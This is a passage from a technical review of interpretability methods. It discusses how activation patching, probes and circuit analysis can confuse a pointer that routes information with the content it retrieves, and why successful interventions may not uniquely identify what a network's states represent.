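The network learned this mechanism late. Until about step 800 of training, it guessed digits and was right around 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, where long chains often start. Accuracy rose above 99% only in the last phase, between steps 34,000 and 105,400.

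The first-line shortcut remains in the finished network. A number on the first line reaches the colon by layer 2, and if that number is the answer, patching the colon there changes the output more than 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the colon's state at layer 2 encodes the value of the queried variable, because in these programs that value is the same as the number on the first line, and a donor that changes one changes the other.

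Tests on programs of other lengths suggest that the network takes the number from the first line without following the chain. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on a later line, but when it was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to the first-line shortcut, which seems to work only near the training length. A mechanism that looked up the queried variable would probably not fail in this way.

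These patches identify content but can't locate pointers, because the variable names and references are identical in base and donor. A state that holds only a reference therefore has the same value in both runs. In the terms of the table above, Wu and colleagues ran the content control without the donor that changes both pointer and content.

A donor program could change both the pointer and its content. Suppose the base program is a = 3, b = 7, c = a, and the query is c, so the answer is 3. In the donor, a = 5, b = 9 and c = b, so the answer is 9. Patching the donor's state at the right-hand token of the third line into the base run should give 7 if that state still refers to b, and 9 if it already contains the number. Repeating the patch at each layer would show where the state changes from holding the reference to holding the number.

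Wu and colleagues came closer to changing a pointer and its content separately by dividing the state into parts. They reduced the residual stream to 256 principal components and trained two sparse classifiers on them. The classifier that predicted the number on the right of a line selected 10 components, and the one that predicted the variable name on the left selected 26. Later lines refer to the name on the left, so it serves as an address in this network. Swapping the number components had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name components did in 87.08%.

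The two rates suggest that an address and a number are stored at the same token but in different components. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often swapping one set of components left the other variable unchanged. RAVEL, described in the previous section, scores patches on that kind of selectivity.

Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the values of all the program's variables from the state at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes recovered the correct value for an assigned variable only 30.87% of the time, and the complete list of values 8.90% of the time. They take this as evidence that the network follows the relevant chain without maintaining a full table of values. The low accuracy doesn't contradict the patching experiments, which found single numbers at other tokens.

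### A pointer, an address and a payload

Pretrained models offer less certainty about the mechanism, but they show whether the design works on networks that nobody trained for the test. Prakash and colleagues used it on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container, for example:

Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

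The answer is coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model finds it using "lookbacks", in which the model copies one piece of reference information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and it sits beside the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The copy at the later token is the pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

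The reference information here consists of ordering IDs, which record whether a character, an object or a drink came first or second. The model uses two lookbacks in a row:

1. In the binding lookback, the final token holds the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as a pointer. They match the address at the token "coffee", and the payload is the ordering ID of the drink, "second".
2. In the answer lookback, this "second" becomes the pointer. It leads back to the token "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

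The drink's ordering ID is therefore content in one lookback and a pointer in the next. Between the two lookbacks, the final token would identify the drink by its order, so it would be false to say that the token encodes "coffee".

To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the characters and their objects in the donor and used new drinks. In the donor, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. If the patch at the final token moves the pointer, the model should read the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is neither the base's answer nor the donor's. If the patch moves the payload, the model should answer "tea". The next table includes two more swaps, which test the earlier steps.

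| Tokens patched | What the patch should change | Predicted answer | Layers where the prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | Pointer to the drink | Beer | 34 to 52 |
| Final token | The retrieved word | Tea | After 56 |
| Both drink tokens | Addresses and payloads of the binding lookback | Beer | Best at 33 to 38 |
| Character and object tokens, with the drink tokens frozen | Pointer, but not address | Beer | 20 to 34 |

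After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases tested. Prakash and colleagues describe the "beer" result at layers 34 to 52 as consistent, and plot the accuracy of this and the other swaps at each layer. At the final token, patching the whole state had the same effects as patching only a learned subspace, so the kind of excess effect that DAS can produce doesn't explain the result.

To swap the states at the drink tokens, Prakash and colleagues used a donor with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the state at each drink with the state of the same word in the donor, so only the ordering information changed. This shows that the drink tokens hold the information the lookback needs, but because the swap moved the address and the payload together, it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each.

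The last swap in the table shows that the address and the pointer have to match. Patching the character and object tokens changed the answer only if Prakash and colleagues froze the drink tokens. When they didn't freeze them, the model computed a new address and a new pointer from the same altered source, so the two still matched and the answer usually stayed the same.

Prakash and colleagues found a similar pattern when the story adds that one character can see what the other does. Patching that sentence alone worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked by itself, but both together did. This fits a pointer and an address that have to change together. The payload of this lookback is less certain. They suspect that it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, but say they can't establish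 this using stories with only two characters.

### What the pointer refers to

An ordering ID is enough to pick out the right drink when there are only two, but longer lists show that a pointer can refer to an item in other ways. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed donors that separate three ways of referring. In one example, the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Patching the donor's last-token state into the base run should give "jam" if the state refers to the second pair, "ale" if it refers to Ann, and "pie" if it points directly to that word.

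Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three effects in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2b, with lists of 20 groups of three linked items, position explained almost all of the answers at the start and end of a list but only about 20% of those in the middle. They then fitted the model's predictions with a formula that combines the three kinds of reference. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the combination scored about 0.95, while position alone scored 0.44, less than a uniform guess. An account of the pointer that fits a two-item story may therefore be incomplete for a longer one.

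The "pie" result is ambiguous in the same way as the result from the lookup donor with the old records. "Pie" is also the donor's own answer, so the patch may have carried over either a pointer to the word or the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor's answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the base input. A pointer to "cod" would match nothing there, but if the patch carried over the word itself, the model could still output "cod".

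Patching did not make Gemma-2-2b answer "cod" at the last layer before retrieval, but it did one layer later. The later result rules out the possibility that the model suppresses words missing from its input. So the state contained a pointer at the earlier layer and the answer at the later one.

This case would be difficult for a probe. A pointer that singles out "pie" among all the words in a text must carry a lot of information about "pie", so a probe could probably decode the answer from the earlier state. But the model can't produce the answer from that state unless the word is in the input.

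### Patching only the attention weights

All of these patches replace residual-stream states, which can hold pointers and content at once. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, instead patched attention weights, which only determine where a head reads. Their task adds a change of state:

Box R starts with a rabbit, Box S with a sock and Box T with a toy. An instruction then swaps the contents of R and S, and the question is what Box R holds now.

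When a model reads that the contents of boxes have been swapped, it could work out the new contents of every box immediately, or it could leave the stored contents alone and apply the swap only when it retrieves the answer. Oh and Demberg favour the second account. Patching the model's state at the full stop after the swap sentence affected the answer less than patching it at the colon where the model gives the answer, and the effect was mostly limited to the box in question. It is therefore doubtful that the full stop encodes the new contents of all the boxes.

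They then looked for the attention heads involved. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. They sorted the heads into groups by function. Group B, the "dereferencer", uses the updated reference to find the right place, and group A, the "answer retriever", then reads the object.

The pointer donor lists Box S first, with an egg in it, followed by Box R with a tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, so the model has to read the first object in the list. In the base input, the first object is the rabbit. Patching in the donor's attention weights should therefore raise the model's score for "rabbit". In the content control, the donor keeps the boxes in their original order and changes only the objects, so the score for the donor's answer, "egg", should stay the same. The changes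 in the raw scores, or logits, were:

| Heads patched in Gemma-2-9B | "Rabbit", pointer donor | "Egg", content control |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | +6.79 | +0.26 |
| Group A | +2.17 | −0.29 |

Oh and Demberg call group B the clearest routing group, with weaker contributions from group A and from group C, which comes earlier in the circuit. Group A's score is unsurprising because a head has to attend to an object to fetch it, so changing its attention should change what it fetches. The score concerns group A's attention, so its output could still carry the object.

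The content control is weaker than it looks because only the attention weights come from the donor. The values still come from the base input, which contains no egg, so the patch can hardly raise the score for "egg" even if group B's outputs normally carry an object. A stronger control would also patch the heads' outputs, as the experiments on looped transformers in the first section did. Oh and Demberg also found that patching group A's attention raised the score for "egg" in three other models, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. The score is a logit, which can rise along with the scores of many other words, so the increase may not reflect retrieval of the egg.

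Oh and Demberg's second experiment gives better evidence that group B matches a pointer with an address. They averaged the group's query and key vectors over 100 prompts for each place in the list. The difference between two averages gave them a direction that should change a reference from one place to another. They added these directions to the queries, to the keys, or to both:

| Change to group B in Gemma-2-9B | Shift in attention to the other place | Shift in score to the other object | Attention switched places |
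|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 42% |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 35% |
| Queries and keys together | −0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |

The shift in attention is on a logarithmic scale, so a shift of 2.66 changes the ratio of attention between the two places by a factor of about 14. Changing either the queries or the keys redirected attention, but changing both mostly cancelled the effect. Prakash and colleagues saw the same thing when they altered the source of both copies. The answer still shifted by 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random direction, so its cancellation was incomplete. In the row for box keys, attention moved to the other place but the answer hardly changed, so a shift in attention alone doesn't establish that a head has retrieved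 different content.

The pattern was much weaker in Gemma-3-12B and did not hold in two Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the queries shifted attention by 0.18, about as much as a random direction, while changing the keys shifted it by 1.20. Changing both still gave 0.98. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models rely mainly on information in the keys. They also note that averages can miss references that the model stores non-linearly.

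Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, describe a similar division in three other models. When a flower is red in reality and purple in a portrait, a "value slot" stores each colour and a "router" selects which one the model reads. They used DAS to find the router, a subspace with at most four dimensions. They count only its advantage over random subspaces and a simpler patch. This makes a chance result less likely but doesn't show how the effect compares with that of the whole state.

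### Counting routers mistaken for encoders

These experiments show that a method can confuse a pointer with its content, but not how often that happens. A limited search found no study that counts how often a method labels a known routing component as the encoder of a variable. The available evidence consists of individual cases, such as the base-digit network, where probes decoded a quotient from a stream that passed on only the digit's position. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, the network did not need the decoded directions for depth and distance in the residual stream to solve the task, but changes to queries and keys showed that these directions help determine where a later layer attends.

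Defining the rate requires pairs of a state and a variable, because the same state can be a pointer to one variable and encode another. Let R be the set of pairs (s, V) in which the network uses state s only to select where it reads V. Then

router-for-encoder error rate = pairs in R for which the method claims that s encodes V / all pairs in R

A method that never produces a content claim has an error rate of 0, so the error rate should be reported with a hit rate. Let E be the set of pairs in which s encodes V. The hit rate is the share of pairs in E for which the method produces a content claim. Suppose R has 100 pairs, E has 50, and a method has an error rate of 20% and a hit rate of 90%. It produces 20 false claims and 45 true ones, so 31% of its content claims are wrong.

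Tracr's compiled transformers are the best existing models for such a count, because the program specifies which variables feed a select and which an aggregate averages. In the sort_unique program, for instance, the state that holds target_pos is a routing signal for the numbers that the last head moves. This state encodes the target position, so a claim that it encodes the number moved there would count as an error. InterpBench's models would need extra checks first, since their training doesn't determine how a head computes its output.

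Some compiled programs would need to be left out or handled separately:

- In frac_prevs, patching the routing signal between matching positions never has an effect, so the program can't test whether patching mislabels it.
- Some variables have both uses. In sort_unique, the network compares the input numbers to find their places and later moves the same numbers as content. The labels therefore have to follow each path through the program separately.
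- A head can count by attending. If the number of tokens it selects determines its output, the result depends on the attention weights themselves, and the line between routing and content is blurred.

The error rate would also depend heavily on the donors. If every donor stored the same items as the base, a test based on IIA could label every working router as an encoder. A useful study would report the error rate separately for each set of donors and, for probes, separately for datasets with fixed content and with random content. Attribution and circuit discovery rank components but don't identify what they hold, so they have no such error rate until a researcher adds a rule for turning the rankings into claims about content.

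The benchmark by Khan and colleagues is also small, with only 11 routers. A method that made no errors on 11 independent cases could still have a true error rate as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 cases without an error. Compiled programs could easily supply that many, because they can be generated at random, as Thurnherr and Riesen did, and a script could label the inputs to each select and aggregate.

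## Why a successful intervention may not identify the variable

An error rate for claims about what states represent makes sense only if each state has one correct label. In a trained network, several incompatible accounts may pass all the usual tests, and researchers then can't use a successful patch to choose among them.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Different programs can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks whether only the left input is true and whether only the right one is. The programs always give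 the same answer but use different intermediate variables, so a claim about what a neuron encodes can be true under one program and false under the other.

Méloux and colleagues started from the network and tested every subset of its neurons and connections by deleting the rest. They kept the subsets that still computed XOR without error, and for each of these circuits, they listed the assignments of logic gates to neurons that fit the activations. In a second search, they started from two candidate programs and looked for groups of neurons that matched a program's variables with an IIA of 100%.

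| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Logic-gate readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Perfect placements of the two candidate programs | 159 |

The count of 85 circuits overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because two circuits count as different even if they differ in a single connection. The 159 placements are a more serious problem for claims about what the model's internal states represent, because they passed the swap tests and include placements of both programs.

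The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks but are also far larger, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

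Finding two valid circuits is enough to show that a circuit isn't unique, so there is no need to search a large network exhaustively, which nobody can do. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. The number of possible sets of connections grows so fast with a model's size that some very different sets must produce nearly the same final vector. If the model's top answer scores well above the others, the small difference between these vectors doesn't change it.

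*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The argument from margins suggests the opposite, so the two works may be measuring different kinds of alternative. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven analysis choices and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

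Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only has to predict what the network does or help people control it, and several explanations can do that. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If uniqueness matters, the current tests are too weak, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give a causal reason for every component it leaves out.

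For content claims, the pragmatic view is safe only if the rival accounts agree on every patch anyone might want to run. The letter program and the answer program from the lookup example disagree on some patches. A researcher who accepted the answer program because it had passed every test with unchanged records would make wrong predictions when the records changed.

Additional interventions can sometimes decide between rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, c₁ and c₂, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is set to 0, so three circuits pass the usual faithfulness test: c₁, c₂, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between c₁ and c₂. When the input is 1 and c₁ is set to 0, the network still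 outputs 1 because c₂ is intact, whereas a circuit containing only c₁ would output 0. The same test on c₂ rules out the circuit containing only c₂, which leaves the one with both nodes.

### An effect that depends on the rest of the network

In the same small network, the size of a patching effect depends on the direction of the patch. Patching c₁ from a run on input 0 into a run on input 1 doesn't change the output, but patching it from a run on 1 into a run on 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. The size of the effect therefore doesn't settle whether c₁ is important.

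Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that patching in general has two answers to this question. Let x and x′ be two inputs, and write Y(x, s(x′)) for the output on x when state s takes its value from x′. Then

natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(x) − Y(x, s(x′))

pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(x′, s(x)) − Y(x′)

interaction (INT) = NIE − PIE

Both effects come from patching s, with the roles of base and donor reversed. The pure effect measures what s contributes while everything that bypasses it keeps its value from x′. The interaction is the part of the natural effect that depends on the rest of the network also having its value from x. With x = 1 and x′ = 0, the effects of c₁ under three ways of combining the nodes are:

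| Output | NIE of c₁ | PIE of c₁ | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either node is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both nodes are 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of the two nodes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction disappears in the last row because averaging is linear. More generally, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ (change in s) · (change in what bypasses s) · (largest curvature of the later computation)

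Similar inputs therefore keep the interaction small. In GPT-2 small, when the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking attention heads by either effect gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was only 0.51 on the indirect object task when the donor input used entirely new names, and 0.15 for the same setup in GPT-2 medium.

The NIE and PIE of a routing signal can have opposite signs. Suppose x has the records A=3 and B=7 and the query A, and x′ has the records A=9 and B=5 and the query B. The query state's NIE is 3 − 7 = −4 and its PIE is 9 − 5 = +4, so the interaction is −8. The head output's NIE and PIE are both 3 − 5 = −2, so its interaction is 0. A routing signal has no single effect size because its effect on the output depends on the values stored where it could point. But a zero interaction doesn't prove that a state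 holds content, because the query state's interaction would also be 0 if x′ had the same records as x.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for the heads of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The effects are changes in the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong name:

| Head | Role | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the answer to the end | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
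| Layer 8, head 6 | Passes on the repeated name's position | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |

When the model's 144 heads are ranked by NIE, the head that passes on the position comes 1st and the copying head comes 12th. But when they are ranked by PIE, the copying head comes 1st and the head that passes on the position comes 133rd.

This pattern would be expected if some heads carry the name itself and others carry only a pointer to it. The donor prompts had new names throughout, so in the runs that give the PIE, the right name doesn't occur in the prompt. A head whose output carries that name can still raise its score, but a pointer can't, because the name isn't there to be copied. The experiment resembles the test with "cod" in Gemma-2-2b, although its purpose was different. Vaidvanathan and colleagues offer a related explanation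 for the heads that help detect the repetition, which is that prompts where no name repeats give them no repetition to detect.

However, the sign of the interaction can't by itself identify routing. Two heads that push the model towards the wrong name also have positive interactions, although their NIE and PIE are both negative.

Patching several states at once adds further interactions between them:

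effect of patching a set = sum of the individual NIEs + interactions within every pair and larger group

In the network where either node suffices, both individual NIEs are 0 and the joint effect is 1, due entirely to interaction. In GPT-2 small, patching the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score gap by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the gap by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is patched. A circuit's score therefore depends partly on what the rest of the model is doing. This may also help explain why restoring a few outside signals reversed so many misrankings on InterpBench.

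This undermines the inference from "this head has the largest effect" to "this head holds the variable". It does not refute a content claim that predicts the output for each pair of inputs, as the claims scored by IIA do.

### What gives a state its content

Even a researcher who knows exactly how the lookup network works needs a criterion for saying that the query state holds a letter and not a digit. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the criteria given in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents anything it carries information about. A stricter level requires the information to be useful or in a usable format, and the strictest requires the system to use it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a feature becomes decodable from whether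 later computation uses it.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a version of the strict notion for language models in 2023. In this version, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last condition, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes.

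Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start instead from the program a network implements. If a state in the network corresponds to one of the program's variables, that variable's causal role determines what the state represents. In the shape-matching task, a variable that depends on the right pair of shapes and feeds the final comparison means "the right pair matches". They argue that such a variable meets Harding's three conditions, so the two approaches do not generally conflict.

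When the records in the lookup task are random, measuring information and swapping states both indicate that the query state represents the letter. The state carries information about the letter and none about the digit, and the program that predicts every swap has a variable for the letter in that place. If the records are always A=3 and B=7, neither approach shows clearly which of the two the state represents. The letter now determines the digit, so the state carries information about both, and the network uses the state to get the answer. A program with a variable for the digit in that place also predicts every swap correctly.

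Harding's condition about misrepresentation suggests a way to test whether the query state represents the digit 3. If we change record A from 3 to 5 and leave the query state as it was, a state that represented the digit 3 would now misrepresent the record, and the network should answer 3. It correctly answers 5. Geiger and colleagues arrive at a similar test because they hold that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, which the answer program fails to do.

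The approaches give different results when a variable holds information that nothing uses. Geiger and colleagues describe a second program for the shape-matching task. One of its variables records whether the left pair matches, another computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, and the output copies that answer. Nothing reads the left-match variable, so it fails Harding's condition about use, and patching it has no effect. Yet defining "the right pair matches" as "the two variables have the same value" translates this program exactly into the ordinary one. Under that translation, setting the ordinary program's left-match variable requires replacing the function that computes the answer in the second program, a much larger change than setting a stored value.

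Geiger and colleagues count this as an implementation if such translations are allowed, but doubt that it explains much. The same difficulty arises from the proof that unrestricted maps can align any program with almost any network that solves the task. They reply that implementation alone is a minimal notion and that a useful explanation should describe the network in terms of parts that also work on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't settle which maps to permit.

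Harding's approach ties content to a task, and *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general. For example, a researcher who studied only fixed records could say that the query state represents the digit, but one who studied the same network on random records could not. A content claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs over which it should hold.

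### Assumptions behind causal claims

A claim can also survive because researchers can reinterpret a failed patch. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give an example in which Sofia believes that A causes B, and so predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A, and asks him to try again until A stays the same, so her prediction can't fail. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if interventions are identified this way, every causal model that fits the observational data passes every experiment.

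A researcher who patches a state, gets an unexpected answer and concludes that the patch "must have moved something else" is in Sofia's position. DAS is close to this position during training, because it searches for a patch that produces the predicted answers. The predictions can fail again once the researcher freezes the learned directions and tests them on new kinds of input.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask interpretability researchers to state such assumptions openly, as economists do when they make causal claims. In support, they audited ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. They chose the papers to cover these methods rather than at random, and one person coded them.

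| Finding | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Has a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims | 0 |
| Discusses them partially | 6 |
| Contains a test that could refute an assumption | 0 |
| Contains only a sensitivity analysis | 3 |
| Treats a validation score as causal support without stating assumptions | 5 |
| Does so partially | 3 |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu also audited a further 30 papers and found the same substitution of scores for assumptions in 19 to 26 of them, depending on how they resolved disagreements between two coders. They found no paper with a section on assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and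 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu don't claim to have measured how common the practice is across the field.

For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit includes all causal pathways, the patch doesn't open a dormant one, and the output measure reflects the property of interest. A claim about content also requires donors that separate the content from whatever selects it. Researchers could meet all of Lin and Liu's requirements and still mistake a pointer for the answer if they ran every patch with a donor that has the same records.

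### Rival programs for a compiled network

A compiled transformer may still have these problems. Its weights come from one program, and the compiler records which variable each direction stores, but a different program may also describe the same weights.

The attention head in frac_prevs writes the fraction of x's so far. In a rival program, the head could instead pass on the number of x's, and a later step would divide it by the position. The earlier patch from position 2 of "x a c x" to position 3 counts against the rival, because the network outputs 1/2, whereas the rival program would output 1/3.

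A defender of the rival program could answer that copying the state was the wrong intervention. Transferring a count of 1 from position 2 to position 3 would require writing 1/3 into the state, because the count is the fraction multiplied by the position. With that conversion, the rival program also predicts every result correctly. The weights still provide some evidence against it, because no later step divides anything. But that objection assumes a preference for variables that the network stores and reads directly, and the patching results alone don't justify that preference.

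So the labels give the right answer only relative to a rule about which patches count, such as allowing only patches that copy a state unchanged. Once researchers have fixed the rule, they can check a claim against a compiled model's weights, which they can't do with a trained network. They can also tell that a test is too weak if it accepts a program that the weights rule out.

Compiled models are less useful for studying interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench repository, and in 99 of them every interaction was practically zero. Tracr stores each variable separately, so the effects of a patch and of everything that bypasses it usually add up. An interaction occurs only if a later operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the inputs. In frac_prevs, the routing signal depends only on position, so it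 never differs between matching positions. In sort_unique, both the target places and the numbers change with the input, so it can produce an interaction between a pointer and its content.

Researchers would have to build in redundancy deliberately. A program could compute the same flag by two separate routes and combine them so that either is enough, provided the compiler doesn't merge them. Patching only one route from an input without the flag would then have no effect, even though both would be labelled as carrying it.
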